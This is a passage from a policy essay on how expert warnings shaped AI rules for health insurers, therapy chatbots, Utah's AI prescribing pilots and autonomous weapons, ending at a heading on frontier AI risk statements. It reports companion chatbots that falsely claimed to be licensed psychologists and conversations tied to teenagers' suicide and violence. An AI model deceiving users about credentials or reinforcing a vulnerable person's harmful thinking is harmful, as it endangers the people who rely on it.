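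Experts also cannot control who uses their statements. Most critics of risk scores wanted fewer people in jail, but their statement soon appeared on a bail-bond trade blog as *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments; 27 Leading Researchers Raise Grave Concerns* (2019). *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible* (Clayton, 2020), written by the head of the bail industry's national lobby group, urged state chief justices to drop their support for the tools. In November 2020, after a campaign that bail companies largely paid for, Californians voted down a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment, so the state kept a system that the researchers liked even less.

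Lawyers got further by challenging the secrecy of scores than by challenging their accuracy. Statisticians' doubts about value-added scores were not enough for a US court, which will accept a poor tool so long as it is rational, but the teachers' inability to check their scores was enough to reach trial. An expert who wants to help future claimants might therefore do more good by trying to reproduce an agency's scores, as Rothstein did, than by signing a general warning. But an agency can address the secrecy objection without improving its model. The Public Safety Assessment's points are public, so any defendant can check the arithmetic, and Texas can offer a human scorer to a family that doubts a score. Neither step addresses some experts' objection that the score measures the wrong thing.

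## Health insurers, therapy chatbots and AI prescribing

Doctors and therapists have two advantages over the statisticians who warned about exam grades and teacher scores. US states require a licence to practise medicine or psychotherapy, and both professions have associations that regularly lobby state legislatures. If licensing and lobbying make expert statements more influential, these professions' warnings about AI should have an unusually large effect.

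Expert statements have had a mixed record since 2023. State legislators wrote much of the doctors' advice about health insurers into law. Several states restricted therapy chatbots, but only after families had sued over the deaths of teenagers. Utah let software prescribe drugs and refused its own medical licensing board's request to suspend the programme.

### Insurers that refuse care

US insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, which is called prior authorisation, and they refuse to pay for care they judge medically unnecessary. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors working for the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of software that flagged mismatches between a diagnosis and a test. Cigna replied that the software was simple matching technology,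 and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment.

That June the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, called for closer regulation of insurers' AI and for doctors with relevant expertise to review cases. Its House of Delegates, a voting assembly of doctors from state and specialty societies, adopted the policy. In later principles, the AMA said that insurers' systems should not override clinical judgement or eliminate human review of a patient's circumstances.

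The California Medical Association, the state's main doctors' society, got similar ideas into law. It sponsored a bill called SB 1120, which in California means that it backed the bill from outside and worked with the legislator who introduced it. The law took effect in January 2025 and has these main requirements:

- Only a doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity.
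- Software that helps with these decisions must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and cannot rely solely on data about groups of patients.
- The insurer must apply the software fairly, review its performance periodically and let state regulators inspect it.

Other states followed in 2025. Texas barred insurers from using an automated system to make even part of a decision to refuse care. Arizona passed a law requiring a medical director, from July 2026, to individually review each refusal made on grounds of medical necessity. Maryland and Nebraska passed laws closer to California's.

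This is step five on the scale of uptake, and the doctors' influence is easier to trace than in most earlier cases because a medical society sponsored the first of these laws. But the AMA's delegates were probably reacting to the Cigna report. The federal government had also told private Medicare plans in April 2023 to judge each patient's circumstances individually. In December 2024 a gunman killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, the largest US health insurer, and the anger at insurers that followed may have helped the 2025 bills. It could not have influenced the California law, which the governor had signed two months before the killing.

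Requiring a human to make the decision doesn't guarantee that they give it much thought. Cigna's doctors had signed the refusals that ProPublica described, so a rule requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing. California's requirement to consider the patient's history is stricter, but an inspector would have to examine individual cases to check whether the reviewer had done so. No study seems to have measured whether insurers have refused less care since the law took effect.

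The state laws also do not apply to many patients. Federal law exempts employers from state insurance rules if they pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and these employers cover roughly six in ten workers who have insurance through their jobs. In January 2026 the federal government began a six-state trial in which contractors use AI to help review some treatments under traditional Medicare and earn a share of the money they save. A clinician must still confirm each refusal.

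In June 2026 the AMA went further and opposed using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for doctors in coverage decisions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. The AMA also promised to press for annual reviews of insurers' tools, and for extra audits whenever an insurer significantly changes a model, its training data or its clinical guidelines. Insurers can update a tool after getting it approved, so a single review would soon be out of date.

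### Chatbots that pose as therapists

Some companies sell chatbots as mental-health support. Others sell companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, could create their own characters, some of which claimed to be licensed psychologists.

In February 2025 Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, warned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about chatbots that pose as therapists. According to the New York Times, he argued that companies had built them to reinforce what a user thinks, whereas a therapist will often challenge it, and that this could lead vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. He cited two lawsuits against Character.AI. One concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after talking with its characters, including one that claimed to be a licensed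 therapist. The other concerned a 17-year-old in Texas who became violent towards his parents.

Evans was asking the agency to use its existing power over companies that deceive their customers. A chatbot's claim to hold a psychologist's licence is plainly false, and a screenshot is enough to prove the chatbot made it. Proving that a conversation damaged someone's mental health is much harder.

The association then issued two health advisories, its term for public guidance on a risk. In June 2025 it asked developers to build safeguards for adolescents, including protection from simulated relationships that exploit them. In November it warned people not to rely on general-purpose chatbots or wellness apps in place of care from a qualified professional.

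In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The order did not require any company to change its product. The association's request to the FTC therefore rates step two.

The states went further. In August 2025 Illinois banned anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the patient's consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions. They may not let it talk to patients as a therapist, make treatment decisions on its own or detect emotions. The state department that licenses therapists can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

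Social workers did much of the lobbying in Illinois and in Nevada, which had passed a related law in June. Nevada's law forbids AI companies to claim that their products can provide mental-health care. A California law of October 2025, co-sponsored by the state's medical association, forbids AI products to suggest that their advice comes from a licensed health professional and lets licensing boards enforce the ban. These laws extend the old offence of posing as a licensed practitioner to cover software.

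Because of the Illinois law, Slingshot AI stopped offering its therapy app, Ash, in the state. The company complained that the law banned apps like its own and left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The complaint is self-serving but partly right. The law restricts what companies may call therapy much more than what people may discuss with software, so someone in Illinois can still tell ChatGPT about their depression every night because OpenAI doesn't sell it as a therapist.

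Unlike states that wanted a ban, Utah passed a law in 2025 that lets companies offer mental-health chatbots if they tell users they are talking to AI and protect users' data. The state had already relaxed some rules for ElizaChat, a mental-health app that schools can offer teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

### Why Character.AI shut out minors

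On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that within a month it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a large concession, since teenagers were a conspicuous part of its audience. In April 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had assessed companion chatbots with a Stanford psychiatry laboratory and concluded that nobody under 18 should use them.

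But the company was under several other kinds of pressure:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The mother of the Florida boy sues Character.AI |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue, and the company announces a separate model for teenagers |
| February 2025 | Evans warns the FTC |
| May 2025 | A federal judge refuses to dismiss most of the Florida case |
| September 2025 | More families sue, the FTC opens its inquiry, and parents testify in the Senate |
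| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots, which lets injured users sue |
| 28 October 2025 | Two senators propose a national ban on AI companions for minors |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces its restriction |

Character.AI made its first concession, the model for teenagers, before the psychologists warned the FTC. It attributed the second to news reports, questions from regulators, and the views of safety experts and parents. That gives experts some credit, but a company's public explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with several of the families.

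Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI did not shut teenagers out of its chatbot. Parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, and the next month it introduced parental controls. The psychologists' advisories applied to both companies, so they cannot explain the different responses. Character.AI had faced lawsuits for longer, and its whole business was the kind of conversation the parents blamed. ChatGPT had many other uses, so OpenAI could keep its teenage users by promising to make those conversations safer.

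Character.AI's restriction reached step four, probably mainly because of the deaths and lawsuits. Without them, Evans would have had much less to show the FTC. The experts seem to have had more influence on the laws against chatbots posing as therapists, where they supplied the legal argument. In the laws on AI companions, including California's, the children's deaths and their parents' testimony seem to have mattered more. This fits Finnemore and Sikkink's observation that norms spread more easily when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm with an obvious cause.

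### Utah's prescription refills

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, but only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. For medicine, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

In January 2026 the two bodies let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The programme covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI may not start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan. A renewal costs the patient $4. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore,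 the main legal worry is that software that makes clinical judgements and prescribes drugs is practising medicine. The agreement addresses this by waiving some of the rules.

The doctors and physician assistants on the state's medical licensing board learned of the programme after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members wrote to the AI office, strongly recommending that the state suspend the programme immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

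The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that the board's role is advisory, and that under the state's open meetings law its members could issue such recommendations only from a public meeting. Officials also argued that the programme was still in its first phase, in which a doctor checks every renewal before the pharmacy gets it. In the second phase a doctor checks soon afterwards, and in the third doctors check only a random sample. The office can cancel the programme if it misses its safety targets.

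The early evidence favoured the state. KPCW's *Medical licensing board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (2026) reported in May that the state had been told of no serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. This is reassuring about the first phase, but doctors were still approving each renewal, so it is weak evidence of how the AI would perform without them.

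In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), a society of 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, made a narrower request than the board's. It asked that renewals not become autonomous until independent evidence showed that this was safe and effective. The College argued in its letter that agreement between the AI and the reviewing doctors was not enough evidence. A doctor who sees the software's answer first may trust it too much (automation bias), and the AI and the doctor can agree on a renewal while both miss a worsening illness.

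### A joint statement and an acne app

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health said that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions, for acne. A few days earlier, six of the largest US doctors' organisations, including the AMA, had released a joint statement on AI in medicine. The statement had little to do with prescribing, so the timing doesn't show that Utah ignored the doctors.

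The organisations were responding to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who told a summit on 29 September that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better*). They replied that such claims diminish doctors' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. Littrell dates their statement to 30 September, but the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) is dated 1 October. The statement urged care but made no specific request, so Utah had none to refuse. The state must also have negotiated the Nolla agreement well before the statement came out.

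A Nolla patient, who must be at least 18, pays $4.99 a month, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It can prescribe only drugs that patients apply to the skin, and it passes other cases to a clinician. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of oversight:

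| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription in advance |
| Two, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move up a stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A hundred patients are too few to rule out rare harms. If the AI's prescriptions seriously injured 1 patient in 100, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no injuries among the first 100. Nolla's medical adviser said the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. Acne creams are also much safer than most prescription drugs, but the same test would be inadequate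 for heart medicine.

The licensing board's letter may have changed how Utah prepared the second programme. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, said board members had helped develop it. Consulting the board answers one of its complaints. But its main request, to suspend the refill programme, reached only step two, and Utah later approved software that starts treatments as well as renewing them.

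The AMA took its clearest stand afterwards. In March 2026 AMA members had submitted *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), which proposed model laws to stop AI from replacing doctors in prescribing and to keep the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling licences for AI. In August the association published a framework that insisted on a central role for doctors. In November it announced a new policy headlined "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". However, Utah had only waived rules for Nolla's AI for a year and had never offered it a licence, so a ban on licences would not stop a state from granting another such waiver.

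### Malpractice reaches doctors and misses apps

Even without a licensing rule, doctors have a strong reason to be careful with AI. Richard Anderson, who heads a large malpractice insurer, said on a podcast that if a doctor follows AI advice that departs from the standard of care and the patient does badly, the doctor has by definition violated that standard. If the patient does well, there is no lawsuit, but the doctor gets no reward.

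Suppose that the usual treatment for a condition harms 8 patients in 100, and software recommends an unusual one that harms 4. A doctor who follows the software could lose a lawsuit over each of those 4 patients, but would be protected if the usual treatment harmed 8, because it is accepted practice. Anderson expects this imbalance to slow the adoption of AI. Malpractice law therefore gives doctors a reason to follow their profession's caution even when it is mistaken.

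The AI industry has made the opposite argument. An OpenAI manager told the September summit that failing to get a second opinion from AI is already malpractice, and Kennedy attributed a similar view to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Courts consider both custom and professional societies' advice, so a doctor sued for not consulting AI could cite the joint statement, in which six medical societies reject the idea that doctors need to. That defence will weaken as more doctors use AI. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 81 per cent said they used AI professionally, more than twice the share in 2023.

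The doctors in that survey also ranked clear rules on liability among their top priorities for regulation. Since 2019, the AMA's policy has been that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. In October 2026 the AMA proposed a framework for clinical AI liability that called for clear accountability. Such rules would mostly affect AI that doctors and hospitals use. They could protect a doctor from paying for a developer's mistake and give the developer a reason to test its product more thoroughly.

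A consumer app has no doctor to sue, no malpractice insurer to raise its premiums and no licence to lose. Its maker usually states in the terms of service that it does not give medical advice. Anyone it harms has to rely on other legal claims, such as product liability in the Character.AI case. The AMA has also asked the Food and Drug Administration to oversee generative AI in medicine according to risk. Such oversight could cover some of these apps, but a company can often avoid the agency's rules by presenting its app as a general wellness or information product.

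Utah's agreement with Nolla is stricter than this in one respect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company's terms from disclaiming or limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It also preserves the right of patients, and of every state body except the licensing division, to seek remedies for physical harm under laws the agreement does not waive. Utah thus loosened licensing, the profession's own means of control, but kept ordinary lawsuits. A patient who has a bad reaction to a Nolla prescription may have a better legal claim than someone who followed a general chatbot's advice about the same rash.

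### Are doctors protecting patients or their fees?

Doctors and therapists lose money if patients turn to cheaper software, so a deployer can dismiss their warnings as protectionism. The AMA has long fought to stop nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others from taking over doctors' work, which it says threatens patient safety. It makes much the same argument against AI. When Illinois announced its therapy law, the state said the law would protect therapists' jobs as well as patients.

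The objection applies to insurers too. Doctors earn more when insurers refuse less, and some of the care insurers refuse is unnecessary, as medical societies acknowledged in their Choosing Wisely lists. A rule that makes refusals slower and more expensive will protect some unnecessary care as well as necessary care.

A self-interested warning can still be right. One way to check whether self-interest is driving a warning is to see whether people with no income at stake agree with it. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote to Utah in support of the licensing board's call for suspension. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, wrote that the refill programme addresses real shortages of doctors and has meaningful safeguards, though she also discussed its drawbacks. This division among independent observers suggests that doctors had a reasonable but not overwhelming case.

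Another check is whether any evidence would satisfy the experts. The American College of Physicians said it would oppose autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence showed that they were safe. A company could meet that condition by running a good trial. Bruce's *AMA* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, reported the AMA's similar view that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. But no trial result could satisfy a rule that AI can never hold a licence. The two positions are compatible if evidence can justify a larger role for AI under a doctor's supervision but never independence. Someone who cannot afford a doctor may wonder why an AI shown to be safe still needs supervision.

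The evidence on therapy chatbots is also more mixed than the laws imply. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety more than being on a waiting list did. The researchers monitored the chatbot's messages. Many people without a chatbot would have had no therapist either, so a ban that treats such a tool like a chatbot character pretending to be a psychologist may protect therapists more than patients.

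### What separated the three outcomes

Who stood to lose from following the advice mattered more to the outcomes than the self-interest objection, which applied in all three cases and which legislators mostly overlooked in the first two. When California restricted insurers, the immediate costs fell on companies that many voters disliked, and patients expected to gain. When Illinois restricted therapy apps, a few start-ups lost customers, while most people could go on using the chatbots they already had. Suspending the refill programme would have taken a $4 service away from patients who had trouble seeing a doctor. Boyd told KSL that people were dissatisfied with long waits and high prices, and doctors' letters did little to address those complaints.

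The cases also differ in whether anyone could identify a victim. Patients whom insurers had denied coverage and parents who had lost children testified and sued. The refill programme had no known serious injury, so its critics had to rely on harm that might occur in later phases.

Control of licences mattered less than it first appears. Doctors do not license insurers, so they succeeded there because they lobbied and because insurance regulators already had power over the companies. In Illinois the licensing department enforces the therapy law, but legislators first had to extend its authority. In Utah the state controls the licensing system, and the doctors on the board only advise it. The legislature had created a way to waive the rules two years before the board objected, and the licensing division signed the waiver.

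The medical profession may have more influence on Utah's programmes if something goes wrong. Under the pilot's rules, a serious injury among Nolla's early patients would keep the company from moving to the next stage, which has looser oversight. The board's members would then be asking officials to respond to an actual case.

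## Autonomous weapons

The doctors on Utah's licensing board could only ask officials to stop. AI researchers who object to a weapon sometimes have more leverage, because the people building it may need their help. Since 2015, overlapping groups of researchers have threatened to withhold that help and asked governments for a treaty.

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention, which is close to the working definition in *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group GGE on LAWS.

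### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre for AI and national defence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times reported that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised a protest letter that 56 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories threatened to boycott all collaboration with KAIST until its president, Sung-Chul Shin, promised that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join any research project that involved it, according to Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

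The letter was due out on 4 April. After a journalist contacted the university, Shin denied any intention of working on such weapons. By 5 April the press had reported his pledge that KAIST "will not conduct any research activities counter to human dignity", including research on weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh consulted the other signatories, and on 9 April, five days after the letter was due out, Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reported that they had ended the boycott.

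The researchers wrote in the letter that they had already sought these assurances privately and not received them, but the public threat got an answer in about a day. The boycott and the press coverage came at the same time, so it is impossible to say which worried Shin more.

KAIST gave up little by making the pledge. Shin maintained that the university had never planned to build such weapons, and the centre stayed open. Taipei Times (2018) reported that the centre's declared work included command systems, aircraft training, object tracking and navigation for large uncrewed undersea vehicles. The Korea Times (2018) reported that Walsh still had unanswered questions, partly because he had been told that the centre had four autonomous weapons projects, one of them a submarine. It also noted that KAIST had described Hanwha Systems as only an "IT firm" and removed news of the opening ceremony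 from its website.

KAIST gave the signatories the assurance they asked for, but nobody outside KAIST is known to have checked whether any project changed. The case reaches step three on the scale of uptake if the assurance ruled out work that KAIST would otherwise have done, and step two if it didn't.

Hanwha would have been harder to pressure, since an arms company can manage without academic visitors. Norway had excluded the company from its national investment fund on ethical grounds in 2008, and in 2018 the researchers said Hanwha was still making cluster munitions.

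### Letters to governments

In July 2015, Walsh and the Future of Life Institute released an open letter, signed by thousands of researchers, that asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories argued that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable. They also argued that the weapons would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators because, unlike nuclear bombs, they need no rare materials. In August 2017, the founders of 116 AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk, wrote to the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The founders implored governments to find a way to protect everyone from the dangers, but did not explicitly ask for a ban.

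Diplomacy on autonomous weapons began before the letters. The CCW states first met on the subject in 2014, after a campaign by Human Rights Watch and other groups. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which consists of government delegations despite its name. The 2015 letter may have contributed to that decision. The 2017 letter came out after the group was set up, on the day originally planned for its first meeting, which the UN had cancelled because some states had not paid their dues.

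CCW decisions need consensus, so one state can block any of them. In 2021 a review conference, which the parties hold every five years, agreed only to keep talking, according to Fortune (2021). The group's instructions have since become slightly more definite:

| Year | What the states told the group to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" |
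| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, with its legal status undecided |

The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reported that the text defines these weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. It also reported that campaigners objected because the text does not address weapons designed to strike people directly.

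### What states agreed in November 2026

Before the review conference of November 2026, seven countries led by Austria, Brazil and others proposed negotiating a binding protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

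The conference ended on 21 November. States agreed that the expert group would spend two more years developing an instrument, and that they would then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework (JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, or that the instrument would prohibit anything.

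*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) described how the text was weakened overnight. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also described hours of argument over a few words. It listed Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

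The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). Both reactions are reasonable, because the group has moved from discussing measures to drafting a document, but any state can still prevent that document from becoming binding. The request for a ban has reached step two more than eleven years after the first letter.

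### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. After Google's part in it became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. More than a thousand academics supported them in an open letter, and about a dozen employees reportedly resigned.

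On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out weapons, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The press reported that Google's share of the contract was about $9 million, although some executives had hoped for far more. Google was competing for scarce AI specialists, and the petition came from people it wanted to keep. Hagendorff's explanation, that the company feared for its reputation, is hard to separate from its need for these specialists, since a bad reputation among engineers makes hiring them harder.

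The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In 2024 Palantir won a contract for the Maven software worth up to $480 million.

Staff protests later had much less effect at Google. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. That May nearly 200 people at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, signed a letter asking it to end military contracts, and Time reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles. Two executives explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

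The withdrawal therefore scores step three, because it lasted less than seven years as a policy and did not stop the military project. It still shows that staff can put pressure on an employer without a regulator's help. The hook depends on how badly the company needs those people and how many of them would really leave. In July 2018, thousands of researchers and more than 150 companies and organisations pledged not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. This general pledge is a weaker hook than the petition, because an arms company loses nothing when people who would never have worked for it promise not to.

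### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the refusal came from a company rather than its staff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes this chronology from the later court opinion.

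In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Before the deadline, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. They argued that the department was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, which it said contained safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the wording OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and barred its AI from independently directing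 weapons only where human control is required by law or by the department's own policy, which the department can rewrite.

The letter did not stop the agreement. In early March, OpenAI added clearer limits on domestic surveillance after widespread criticism, including from its staff, customers and the press, so it is hard to credit the employees with more than a share of this partial change.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google also backed Anthropic in a court brief. Anthropic had sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, finding "ample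 support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Buyers can use contracts to enforce expert advice, but here the buyer used that power to remove limits that its supplier, Anthropic, wanted. Anthropic kept its terms and lost the customer, and the department could turn to suppliers that accepted the department's terms.

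### Why a university yielded and the major powers did not

| | What the objectors could withhold | Who had to agree | Would rivals gain from restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 2018 | Visits, invitations and joint research | One president | Hardly |
| Treaty letters, 2015 and 2017 | Almost nothing that governments lacked | Every state in the CCW | Yes, militarily |
| Project Maven, 2018 | The labour of scarce engineers | One company | Yes, other contractors |
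| Anthropic, 2026 | Its own models | One department | Yes, other AI companies |

The researchers who wrote to KAIST had leverage because they threatened to withhold their own collaboration. A university's standing depends partly on working with foreign scientists, and nobody else could supply Hinton's or Russell's goodwill. They had no comparable leverage over Russia or the United States, because governments can hire from arms companies and from the many engineers who do not share the researchers' objections.

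Agreement is harder with many decision-makers, even if each is easy to persuade. At KAIST one person could decide the matter in an afternoon, whereas a CCW text needed the acceptance of all 128 parties. If each party had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28 per cent. The real odds were worse, because a few states opposed binding rules throughout.

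Giving way is riskier for a government with military rivals than it was for KAIST, which did not expect another university to overtake it by building the weapons it had renounced. A general would expect an enemy to benefit from such restraint, and the arms race predicted in the 2015 letter gives each government a reason not to stop first. The researchers proposed a treaty that would bind every state, but it would have to reassure even the most suspicious one. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance, since a drone may need only a software update to start choosing its own targets.

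The Maven and Anthropic cases suggest that withholding something the Pentagon wants may not be enough, since it found substitutes both times. The refusals changed who did the work more than what the military did. They would have had more effect if most of the leading suppliers had refused together, as the Google and OpenAI employees had hoped. The need for joint refusal is also relevant to staff petitions about the pace of AI.

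The four cases also differ in how much the objectors asked for. Shin had only to renounce something he said he did not want, while the objectors asked states to give up weapons that their armed forces were developing or already using. This may explain as much of the difference in outcomes as the boycott does, and four cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider this. Leaving the CCW process would remove the veto, but Russia, Israel and the United States would probably stay out, so the treaty would initially bind the countries least likely to use the weapons.

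### The language of human control

Defenders of the letters reply that the letters changed how governments talk. "Meaningful human control" was a specialist phrase in 2013, and the 2015 letter introduced it to a much wider public. Shin used the phrase in his pledge because the boycott letter had demanded it, which is as clear an example of influence as any in this field. The Red Cross now uses the phrase when it asks for a treaty, and the expert group affirmed the idea in its September 2026 text.

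Article 36, a small British disarmament group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, two years before the researchers' 2015 letter. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", looser wording that the United States has preferred ever since. Campaigners and diplomats would probably have spread the idea without the letters, though perhaps more slowly.

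Countries that agreed on the words also disagree about what they require. After the expert group finished its text, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards", according to the United Nations transcript. It added that they do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. On that reading, a commander who sets an area and a time limit and then lets a drone choose its targets might already be exercising enough control.

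At the 2026 conference Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons, and the United States favoured voluntary norms. Neither position openly defends letting machines kill without human control. Finnemore and Sikkink test for a norm by looking for excuses, and by that test the norm of human control has some influence on what governments are willing to say. However, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts.

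## Statements on frontier AI risk, 2023 to 2025

Between March 2023 and October 2025, experts and public figures issued four prominent statements about the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that build these models expect to lose a great deal if they stop while their rivals continue, whereas KAIST gave up little when it renounced autonomous weapons.

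| Statement | Request | Addressed to | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories would not agree | About 31,800 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody in particular | More than 350 at launch |
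| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026 | Governments | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Nobody in particular | About 134,000 |

### The pause letter

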